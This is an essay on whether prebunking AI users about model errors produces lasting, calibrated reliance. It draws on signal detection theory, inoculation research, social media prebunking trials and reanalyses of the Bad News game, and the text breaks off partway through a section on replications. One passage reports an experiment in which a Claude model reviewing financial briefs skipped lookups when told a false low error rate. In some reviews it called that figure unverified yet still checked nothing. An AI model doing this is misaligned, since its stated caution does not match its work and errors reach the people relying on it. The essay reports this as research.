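# Can prebunking users about model errors produce lasting, calibrated reliance?

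## What calibrated reliance means and what prebunking would have to do

People who use an AI chatbot decide many times a day whether to accept an answer or check it first. For example, an office worker writing a memo might ask a chatbot for a supplier's revenue last year and get a figure in a clear, confident sentence. Checking the figure in the supplier's annual report would take about three minutes, while correcting an error after the memo goes out would take about an hour. Most of the chatbot's figures are right, and the wrong ones look much like the right ones.

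Prebunking, also called inoculation, might help this person. In misinformation research, it means warning people about a kind of error or trick, and showing them weakened examples of it, before they encounter the real thing. With AI, it would mean showing users early on how a model fails, with examples such as an invented citation or warm praise for a bad plan. The hope is that users will then check the answers that need checking and accept the rest. For that to happen, they would have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just grow more suspicious, and the improvement would have to last.

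### Accepting and rejecting answers

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, set out the possible results in a two-by-two table:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| **AI's answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

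Calibrated reliance means accepting the AI's answers when they are right and rejecting or checking them when they are likely to be wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer because the deadline is close. Underreliance can also be harmful, and includes algorithm aversion, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using the system altogether.

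The table simplifies real use. A chatbot's answer can be half right, and a user who seems to accept it may already have thought the same thing. The table also classifies reliance by outcome, which is only known in hindsight. Passi et al. give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the rare case where it errs, the table counts this as overreliance, even though following the AI was clearly the sensible policy. Most experiments still grade reliance by outcome because the researchers know the right answers. The office worker doesn't know them and needs a policy that works well over many answers.

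### Telling answers apart and trusting less

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition that requires people to distinguish right advice from wrong and then act on the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish between cases. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, quantifies this distinction.

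Imagine that every answer stirs some doubt in the user, and that wrong answers on average stir more. The user flags an answer as suspect when the doubt passes a certain level. Discrimination is the gap between the average doubt that wrong answers stir and the average doubt that right ones stir, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). Response bias is the level of doubt at which the user starts flagging. To get d′ from data, researchers take the share of wrong answers that the user flagged and the share of right answers that the user flagged, convert each into a position on the bell curve (its z-score), and subtract:

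d′ = z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of right answers flagged)

Suppose a user goes through 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Before any training the user flags 4 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. The shares are 40% and 10%, the z-scores are −0.25 and −1.28, and d′ is about 1.03. Here are two ways the same user might come out of a prebunking lesson:

| | Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | Right answers flagged (of 90) | d′ | Answers sorted correctly (of 100) |
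|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 4 | 9 | 1.03 | 85 |
| After: blanket distrust | 6 | 20 | 1.02 | 76 |
| After: better discrimination | 7 | 9 | 1.81 | 88 |

Under blanket distrust the user catches two more errors, and a researcher who counted only caught errors would report a success. But d′ has not changed. The user has lowered the level of doubt that triggers a flag, and so also flags 11 more right answers. In setting up its own detection model, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes the extreme case, in which false alarms carry no penalty and rejecting everything detects every error. Some studies report the area under the ROC curve instead of d′, which is the chance that the user doubts a randomly chosen wrong answer more than a randomly chosen right one. In this example it rises from about 0.77 to 0.90 with better discrimination and does not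 change with blanket distrust.

Without training, people seem rather bad at telling when an AI is right and when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included spotting skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own view, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. People in these studies mostly kept their own view, so making them more suspicious would have led them to miss even more right answers. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve discrimination. However, these were yes-or-no tasks on which people could form a view unaided. Chatbot users often have no answer of their own, so overreliance may well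 be the more common error there.

### When a check pays for itself

Flagging an answer need not mean throwing it away. The office worker can open the annual report, and a check of this kind pays when

chance of error × loss averted > cost of the check.

If a check takes 3 minutes and a missed error causes 60 minutes of rework, the threshold for checking is a 3/60, or 5%, chance of error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same logic and adds the chance that the check finds the error. If the office worker would notice a wrong figure only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

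Their model also suggests that correcting people's beliefs may not fix their reliance, because workers who are poor at finding errors can rationally hand tasks over without checking the results, even when they know exactly how often the AI fails. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, similarly argue that explanations had often failed to curb overreliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. When checking is this difficult or laborious, a vivid lesson about AI errors changes little unless it also makes checking easier or more effective.

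For everyone else, the value of a lesson depends heavily on how often the model errs. The next table uses the flagging rates of the three users above to show how many minutes each would spend on checks and rework per 100 answers. It assumes that a check always finds the error and that each user's flagging rates for right and wrong answers stay the same whichever model they use.

| Policy | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
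|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 600 min | 60 min |
| Check everything | 300 min | 300 min |
| Check what the untrained user flags | 399 min | 67 min |
| Check what the blanket distruster flags | 318 min | 92 min |
| Check what the better discriminator flags | 228 min | 50 min |

At a 10% error rate, blanket distrust is better than no lesson, because the average answer is above the 5% threshold and the user needs to check more. Checking everything would be better still. At a 1% error rate, checking everything takes five hours to prevent one hour of rework, and a user with blanket distrust does worse than one who never checks. Only the user who is better at telling wrong answers from right ones saves time overall by checking.

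To raise an answer's chance of error from 1% to above the 5% threshold, a cue must be a little over five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The untrained user's flags are four times as common among wrong answers, the blanket distruster's 2.7 times, and the better discriminator's seven times, so only the better discriminator's flags meet this requirement. The more reliable the model, the better the cues must separate wrong answers from right ones. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes can't do this, because it applies equally to every answer.

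Some of those cues could come from the software. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, recommends asking vendors less about accuracy and more about whether a tool signals its likely errors and whether users can trace its citations. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the best policy for someone who has a signal of correctness that takes little effort to get and a check that takes much more. The user accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and uses the more demanding check for the rest. In the office worker's case, the upper threshold is a 95% chance of being right, which is equivalent to the earlier 5% rule.

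There is a reasonable argument for erring on the side of suspicion. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches drafts for errors and whose belief about the error rate is off by a factor of ten. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who believes the model is ten times better than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times worse loses about 7. This holds only where the model errs often enough to make checking worthwhile, which is the case in the left-hand column of the table above but not the right.

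Lijo also tested a Claude model as a reviewer of AI-drafted financial briefs, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, none got through. Adding an instruction to treat the track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it did look at a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

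Users have to check many answers to learn the true error rate. By the statistical rule Lijo applies, a user has to check 59 answers of one kind and find them all right before claiming with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 5%.

### McGuire's inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s and introduced its comparison to vaccines. He reasoned that people don't learn to defend beliefs that nobody disputes, and that a weakened attack on such a belief could stimulate their defences without overwhelming them.

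An inoculation has three ingredients: threat, a weakened dose of the counterarguments, and a refutation that shows why they fail. Threat is the recognition that one's position is vulnerable. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* says it is usually produced by forewarning people that someone will challenge their position. The weakened dose is a mild version of the counterarguments. More threat does not always bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests treating threat as a threshold that the message has to cross to trigger resistance, and as what separates inoculation from ordinary literacy training. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes threat as necessary but not sufficient.

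McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested 168 students on health truisms such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal. Some read arguments for the truism (a supportive defence), some read counterarguments with refutations, and some read both. A strong attack on the truism followed. On a 15-point scale, belief was 12.44 among students who had read nothing and 9.94 after an attack alone. A supportive defence beforehand left it at 10.54, hardly better than no defence. Refutation beforehand kept it at 12.16 when the attack used the same arguments the students had seen refuted. When the attack used new arguments, refutation alone did not help (9.96), but refutation combined with supporting arguments left belief at about 11.25.

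That last result matters for AI because the next error a user meets will rarely be the one from the lesson. McGuire had found protection against new arguments in two earlier studies, which left two days or a week between defence and attack. He guessed that people need time to develop their own arguments.

In passive inoculation people read refutations written for them, and in active inoculation they write their own. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two forms had the same effect in the first inoculation experiment. The paper describes a replication of the passive form with 679 Dutch students, who faced the attack on their beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after a supportive defence and 2.22 after no treatment. Inoculation therefore reduced the loss of belief but did not prevent it, and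 on antibiotics, one of the two topics, it did no better than no treatment. The paper also points out that modern prebunking has moved far from McGuire's original method, which strengthened a belief about one topic, and now teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques.

### The proposal to inoculate AI users

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) applies inoculation theory to AI literacy. Komissarov, who teaches courses on working with AI, presents a framework with eight learning outcomes. The basic one is trust calibration, which means deciding whether to accept each output, verify it or escalate it to a human expert. For example, a learner can accept a birthday poem as it is, but not a contract clause.

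On this account, learners pass through three phases. In the first, they are impressed by the AI and accept its output. In the second, an AI error has consequences for them, and their frustration or embarrassment serves as the threat McGuire described. In the third, they trust the AI for some tasks and check its output on others. The account's central claim is that instruction cannot replace the second phase. It holds that a student who has only heard about hallucinations (fluent, invented content) is less resistant to them than one who has fallen for one.

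The evidence so far is anecdotal. In a course with 57 students in autumn 2025, one student let an AI design a whole program and watched it produce silently wrong results in a live demonstration. After that, the student took over designing the structure and wrote tests. Another student got lavish praise from the AI for a flawed statistical method, and began asking what was wrong with an approach before asking for approval. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust calibration before and after. Komissarov describes the paper as theory-building, not an experiment, and says a test would need random assignment to inoculation, plain instruction or nothing; validated measures; a delayed follow-up of what people do with AI; and a check on whether resistance to one kind of failure carries over to others.

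One step in the argument looks weak even as theory. Komissarov classes the statement that hallucinations exist as a supportive defence, the kind that did poorly in McGuire's experiments. But a supportive defence gives people reasons for what they already believe. Telling a trusting user that chatbots invent things challenges the user's belief, which makes it closer to a forewarning. McGuire's results therefore don't show that such a statement must fail or that being fooled works better. Komissarov also asks whether brief formats, like the 90-second prebunking videos that researchers ran as YouTube adverts, are deep enough for AI.

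### Where the vaccine analogy may break

McGuire's students already held beliefs that he wanted to preserve. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* lists the assumption that people's initial beliefs are accurate among the limits of the classical theory. A new chatbot user may trust too much or too little, and there is no sound belief to protect. Komissarov accepts this difference and speaks of building a new capacity instead, but the old experiments then provide weaker support for the plan.

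Manipulation also leaves visible signs in the text, such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices, which a short lesson can point out. An AI's errors often have no such signs. Ibrahim and colleagues observe in their overreliance paper that language models state fabrications as fluently, and often as confidently, as facts, and that errors become harder to detect as models improve. Prebunking with weakened examples of last year's blatant mistakes might train people to look for signs that the next model's mistakes no longer have.

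The biggest difference is in how people should respond to the messages. Resisting everything a manipulator sends is a fine policy. In McGuire's design every test message was an attack, so a student who had merely become more stubborn would have scored as well as one who had become more discerning. An assistant is right most of the time and has no hostile aim, so someone who resists everything it says loses 90 or 99 good answers to avoid a few bad ones. That resistance would look like success in a trial of AI prebunking that showed people only wrong answers. A trial therefore needs to include right answers too, in roughly their real proportion, and measure how many of them people reject.

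## Prebunking videos tested on social media and how long they work

The largest prebunking trials deal with manipulative social media posts, not AI errors, but they still give the best available estimates of how much a short lesson can teach a large audience and how quickly the effect wears off.

### What the videos taught

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video covers one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (which present two choices as the only ones), scapegoating, or attacks on a person instead of their argument. The videos warn viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explain what is wrong with each technique, and give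 harmless, usually funny examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

The researchers first ran six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. In each, some people watched a prebunking video and others watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, each randomly chosen to be either manipulative or a neutral post with similar content. The neutral posts let the researchers measure discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative posts and of neutral ones, so calling every post manipulative did not count as discernment.

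The paper gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (not the d′ of signal detection theory). In the first five experiments, d for recognising the technique ranged from 0.28 to 0.68. At 0.68, a randomly chosen viewer would do better than a randomly chosen control about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. The effects were smaller for how well people judged a post's trustworthiness (0.10 to 0.32) and for their willingness to share it (0.10 to 0.22), so the effect shrank as the questions moved from what the video taught to how people would use it. Four of the five videos also made viewers more confident in their judgments of manipulative posts.

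### The YouTube trial

The researchers then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as skippable YouTube adverts aimed at American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. Over 15 days the adverts reached about 5.4 million people, about 967,000 of whom watched for at least 30 seconds. Each such view cost about five cents.

Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one quiz question, which asked about the technique used in a headline and offered four possible answers. One headline claimed that society must either improve education or deal with street crime, which is a false dichotomy. In total, 11,432 viewers answered, typically about 18 hours after the video. Another 11,200 people, who met the same criteria but had not seen either video, answered as controls.

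Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than controls. The effect measured as Cohen's h, the difference between two proportions on a transformed scale, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. An h of 0.09 corresponds to a difference of at most about 4.5 percentage points. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) put the trial's gain at 5% to 10%, but only the headline about education and crime (h = 0.21) could have reached the upper end of that range.

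Results varied widely across the six headlines. The video on false dichotomies had a larger overall effect (h = 0.13) than the one on emotional language (h = 0.05). The lowest result (h = 0.01) was for a heartwarming headline about an airline's kindness to its passengers. The emotional language video names anger, fear and disgust, so its viewers may have learned to spot alarming language but not sentimental language. If so, that is a bad sign for lessons about AI, which need to carry over to new kinds of error.

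All six headlines contained a manipulation technique, so the trial can't show whether viewers got better at telling manipulative headlines from neutral ones or just became more likely to see manipulation in any headline. The online experiments suggest that at least part of the gain was a better ability to tell them apart, but they tested people minutes after the video, not the next day. The trial also didn't measure whether viewers believed, shared or checked the headlines, or whether they watched different videos afterwards.

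I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain either.

The quizzed viewers had all let a skippable advert run for 30 seconds, but the controls did not have to meet this condition. Only about 4% of the viewers who got the question answered it.

### A five-month follow-up on Instagram

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the method on Instagram in February 2025. Their 19-second advert about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34, and used the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its weakened example. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign people at random, so the researchers assigned users by birth month, with those born in April, July and October as controls.

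Between one and ten days later, both groups saw a poll with one headline and two answers, fearmongering or false dilemma. Of 403 viewers, 59.6% chose fearmongering, the correct answer, compared with 38.2% of 403 controls. Five months later the researchers polled both groups again, probably reaching different individuals. This time 66.4% of 244 viewers and 44.0% of 432 controls answered correctly. The gap was 21 percentage points at first and 22 points after five months. Viewers also clicked more often on a link to learn about prebunking, though clicks were rare in both groups (0.31% of the times the poll appeared for viewers, 0.11% for controls).

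The gap after this 19-second video was more than four times as large as YouTube's and showed no sign of fading, but the way people were chosen for polling may explain some of it. The researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the advert, about 12% of the people it reached, while the controls included people who would have scrolled past. Assigning people by birth month should make the two groups alike, but polling only these viewers makes them different again. If people who watch such adverts are already better at spotting manipulation, the gap would last for months even if nobody remembered the video. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection and response rates below 1%. They also suggest that the gap may have lasted because a single simple technique is easy to remember.

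The controls' score is odd too. It is below the 50% that guessing would give, so the headline must have drawn most of them towards the wrong answer. The viewers' 60% is only modestly better than guessing. As on YouTube, there was no neutral headline. Google funded the study.

### AI-written prebunks before an election

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, had a stronger design, with random assignment and a placebo, and measured people's beliefs. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write prebunks about voting by non-citizens and about errors in voter rolls. In the two weeks before the election, 5,432 registered voters each received either material on one of these topics or a placebo on a related subject, such as making a plan to vote. About nine in ten received it in conversation with a chatbot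 and the rest as an article. Everyone then read two real articles that spread rumours on their topic and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10.

Average agreement before the study was 4.7. After the rumour articles, it rose by about 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunked group, a difference of 0.32 points. The researchers surveyed 4,385 of the voters again on 11 to 15 November, one to three weeks after the first session. The groups still differed by 0.20 points, a little over 60% of the original effect.

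The pattern was different for confidence in the national vote count, which the prebunks raised by 0.16 points before the election. Afterwards the difference was only 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Republicans, whose candidate had won, became much more confident with or without a prebunk, and this increase was large enough to obscure the prebunks' effect. Articles and chatbots worked about equally well, although the article group was too small for a modest difference to show.

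The prebunks also reduced belief in rumours about the topic a voter had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 at the second wave. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance, and lessons about AI errors would need a similar effect. But the chatbot also drew on general facts about election security, which bear on both topics and could also explain the drop. The rumours people rated were all false, so the drop may also partly reflect general distrust. Researchers still dispute how much such distrust contributes to prebunking's effects.

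### How the effect fades

The most systematic evidence on duration comes from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, who ran five experiments with 11,759 people. They compared three models of why resistance lasts or fades:

- **Motivation:** the warning makes people feel threatened and want to defend themselves, and resistance fades as this motivation does.
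- **Memory:** resistance fades as people forget what the lesson taught them.
- **Memory and motivation combined:** motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, but memory is the main influence on how long the effect lasts.

The experiments tested three kinds of lesson. The first was a text that described the scientific consensus on climate change and warned readers about misleading petitions. Readers afterwards saw such a petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists believe humans are causing climate change. Without the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who saw the petition straight after the text, the average estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

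The second lesson was *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common techniques by spreading fake news. Afterwards they rated how reliable some misleading posts were. The third lesson was the emotional language video from the YouTube trial, mostly in a 30-second version. Participants then saw the same mix of manipulative and neutral posts as in the earlier experiments. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d. The video figures come from the last and largest of the three video experiments.

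| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The rows are hard to compare because they report different outcomes. Only the video row reports discernment, while the text row reports an estimate of one fact. The game row reports how unreliable people found misleading posts, and general suspicion could also explain those ratings.

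In the text row, about half of the effect disappeared in the first eight days. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every eight days, only about 0.07 would have been left after 29 days, rather than 0.28. The loss was therefore fastest at the beginning, as it usually is with forgetting. Maertens and colleagues found no sign of the growth in resistance over the first few days that McGuire's guess about people needing time would suggest.

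The game lost about two-thirds of its effect in nine days, so it seems to have faded faster than the text. The effect after nine days was not statistically significant, but a small effect may well have survived without the experiment being able to detect it. The game's effect at that point (0.24) was about the same size as the video's after 29 days (0.23), but the game experiment had an average of only 135 people per group, compared with 444 for the video.

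Everyone in the video experiment rated posts immediately after watching, and this test gave them practice in using the lesson. Maertens and colleagues report that without a booster, the videos' effect was no longer significant within two weeks, and they count an immediate test as a booster. The month-long effect is therefore that of a video followed by a test, and an advert that people watch without being tested may be much less effective.

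Earlier experiments with *Bad News* support the same conclusion. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), the game's effect lasted at least three months among players who took regular tests. In a second experiment without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

In the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper, one reviewer objected to calling an effect measured at 30 days "long-term" and to the comparison with vaccines, many of which protect people for years or decades. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term, but they added a caution that psychological inoculation protects people less than a vaccine and wears off sooner. They also predicted that more than five boosters would make the effect last for many months, though no one in their experiments received more than one.

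### Which reminders helped

The last video experiment compared several boosters, which people watched about nine days after the first video. One group saw the same video again. Another saw a threat booster, which had emotional music and warnings about manipulation but did not explain how manipulation works. A third saw a memory booster, which repeated the first video's explanation without the music or the warnings. A fourth watched an unrelated video.

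After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 with no booster, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.26 with the threat booster, so reminding people of the danger added almost nothing. The memory booster, which reminded them what to look for, brought the effect back to at least its original strength, at 0.44.

This fits the idea that memory matters most, and across the experiments people who remembered more of the lesson generally resisted manipulation better. But the threat booster didn't increase people's motivation to resist misinformation (d = 0.02), so the experiment can't show what increasing it would do. The repeated video also improved recall slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 against 0.27), yet discernment was about the same as with no booster. If recall alone drove the effect, the repeated video should have worked as well as the memory booster. Perhaps the recall test measured some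 memories that don't help people judge new posts, since it included questions about which examples the video had used.

The evidence for the other boosters was weaker. Reading the climate text a second time left an effect of 0.48 instead of 0.28, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A five-minute extra chapter of *Bad News* improved players' memory of the game but did not significantly change how they rated misleading posts. Many people also dropped out. In the last video experiment, about 60% of those who took the first test were not included in the final analysis.

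### From recognition to behaviour

Recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than noticing it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that the evidence that inoculation improves recognition comes largely from asking people about techniques directly. They found that it had limited effectiveness in a feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

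Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether the emotional language video changed what people posted on Twitter (now X). They ran it as an advert in two campaigns aimed at a total of 967,640 accounts that followed users who had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in what the targeted users posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of posts with links led to unreliable sites, both for users targeted with the prebunking video and for those targeted with a control video.

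The video may still have affected behaviour. Because of the way Twitter matched adverts to accounts, at most about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. They could find significant effects in opposite directions depending on which hours they analysed, which they attribute to noise.

The paper also explains why even a good lesson might change little. Many people share misinformation out of habit or for political reasons, and knowing the technique won't stop them. The lesson can help the rest only if they pay attention to it, see a misleading post before the effect fades, and are about to share that post. The paper mentions that a quiz on spotting internet trolls had a larger effect, but people who took it retweeted less of everything over the following week, so they may just have become more cautious.

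Some of these obstacles should be smaller for AI users. An office worker who asks a chatbot for a supplier's revenue has no political reason to prefer a wrong figure and would want to catch it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will also have more chances to apply the lesson before forgetting it. But chatbot answers don't come with a quiz question about what might be wrong with them. The worker has to remember to check while writing a memo, and then take three minutes to look up the figure in the annual report.

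### What to expect from lessons about AI errors

If lessons about AI errors work like these videos, a short clip could teach large numbers of people to recognise an invented citation or unearned praise for a few cents each. A quiz straight after the clip would probably make the effect last longer, as would a refresher a week or so later. The refresher should show people what the errors look like again, because a bare reminder that AI makes mistakes resembles the threat booster, which did almost nothing. Checking answers at work might also serve as practice and slow forgetting, but none of these experiments tested that.

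The gain may be small, and its value depends on whether users also flag more right answers. The untrained user in the earlier example flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a lesson raised the first figure by five percentage points, about the size of the YouTube effect, it would save about 28 minutes of work per 100 answers with a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If the lesson also raised the second figure by five points, the extra checks would use up about half of that saving. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the lesson would save about three minutes if the user flagged more wrong answers only, but would add a net 12 minutes or so if the user flagged more right answers too.

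## Whether inoculation games sharpen judgment or spread distrust

The YouTube and Instagram trials showed people only manipulative headlines, so the results could reflect either sharper judgment or general suspicion. Psychologists have argued over the same question about *Bad News*, the game from the booster experiments. The data on the game are better because most of the experiments also included a few true items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed those experiments in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* and concluded that the game mainly made players more suspicious of everything. Two years later, a team that included van der Linden, one of the game's developers, reached the opposite conclusion in a much larger reanalysis.

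### The game and its first results

In *Bad News*, the player spends about 15 minutes running a fake news operation, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. Two meters track followers and credibility. To win, the player has to use all six techniques the game teaches: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!*, a related five-minute game, teaches three techniques and deals only with COVID-19.

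Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first evaluation in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five short news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing the game. Ratings of the three false items fell (d of at least 0.30), while ratings of the two true items hardly changed (d of at most 0.04).

This effect may be less well targeted than it looks, because the true items were so familiar that even a game that made people doubt everything might not have changed their ratings. The items were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players had heard both many times and rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before playing. The false items were obscure inventions, such as a delay to *Game of Thrones* over a pay dispute. There was also no control group.

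A 2020 experiment by Basol and others added a control group that played Tetris. Participants rated 18 false items and three true ones that were less obvious, including a report of low viewership for the Super Bowl. Ratings of false items fell much more among *Bad News* players than among Tetris players (d = 0.60), which the researchers took as clear evidence that the game worked. Their paper did not report the ratings of the true items.

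### What the reanalysis found

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the raw ratings from five papers on the two games to draw ROC curves. For each curve, they first counted only items rated 7 as accepted, and calculated the share of true items and the share of false items that were accepted. They repeated this for items rated 6 or 7, then 5 to 7, and so on down the scale. Each step gives a point on the curve, with the share of false items accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of true items accepted on the vertical axis.

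When people become stricter, they accept fewer items of both kinds, so the points move towards the lower left along the same curve. When they get better at telling the two kinds apart, the curve itself bows further towards the upper left and the area under it (AUC) grows. B″D measures bias on a scale from −1 for people who accept everything to +1 for people who reject everything.

The table shows results from three experiments with a Tetris group. The "after" figures are averages of all tests that followed the game.

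| Experiment | Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, one later test | Game | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | Tetris | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, four later tests over 13 weeks | Game | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| | Tetris | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, two later tests over a week | Game | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
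| | Tetris | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In all three experiments, the game group became clearly stricter, and its AUC rose by at most 0.03. In the *Go Viral!* experiment, AUC also rose for Tetris players, probably because the last test used easier items.

Across all the experiments, discrimination improved by d = 0.17 in the groups that played an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the control groups. The difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. The shift towards rejecting items was 0.57 with the games and 0.16 without them, a significant difference of 0.41.

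The second experiment in the table comes from *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, the source of the earlier finding that the game's effect lasts at least three months if players take regular tests. In this analysis, players were still more suspicious after 13 weeks, but they were never better at telling true items from false ones.

The effect also depended on how obvious the items were. In another of the reanalysed experiments, which used two sets of headlines, players became stricter about the set that was harder to judge but not about the easier one. This is a worry for AI users because they often can't recognise a chatbot's right answers as right. If a lesson spreads general suspicion, those are the answers they are likely to doubt.

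The bias index can also mislead, because it goes up whenever people reject more items, even if all the additional items are false. Suppose the user in the earlier example who discriminates better flags seven of the ten wrong answers instead of four, and no more right answers than before. That user's index would still rise, from −0.86 to −0.59. A higher index is therefore a problem only if people also reject more true items, which they did in most of the game experiments.

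### How a gap between averages can mislead

Some of the original papers had compared true and false items and still found an improvement, usually measured as the gap between the average ratings of true and false items. This gap can grow even if people only become stricter.

Before the lesson that produced blanket distrust, the user in the earlier example flagged 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. Afterward, the user flagged 60% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones, a gap of 38 points. The gap widened although d′ stayed at about 1.

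*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) works through a similar example with ratings from 1 to 7. True items seem more truthful than false ones by one standard deviation (d′ = 1) throughout, and only the way people turn their impressions into ratings changes.

| How people use the scale | Average for true items | Average for false items | Gap |
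|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points, no bias | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| More strictly | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no bias | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

From the first row to the second, the average rating falls by 1.94 points for false items and 1.75 for true items. A researcher might conclude from these averages that a lesson had worked mainly on false items, even though nobody had become better at spotting them. In the third row, the gap between true and false items more than doubles because people have switched to extreme ratings. The AUC differs by no more than 0.019 between the rows.

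Higham gives an example from university teaching. After moving from Canada, where the average essay mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it was about 62%, he had to mark his first batch of essays again. He gave lower marks the second time, but his opinion of the essays had not changed.

The same objection applies to the video experiments in the previous section, which also measured discernment as a gap between average ratings. Those experiments included neutral posts, but the gap could still have widened because participants used the rating scale differently.

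### Replications of the game's effect

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best independent test of *Bad News*. Four teams from a class of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the Tetris experiment with their own selection of tweets. Their main change was to use eight true tweets alongside 24 false ones and to plan from the start to analyse both.

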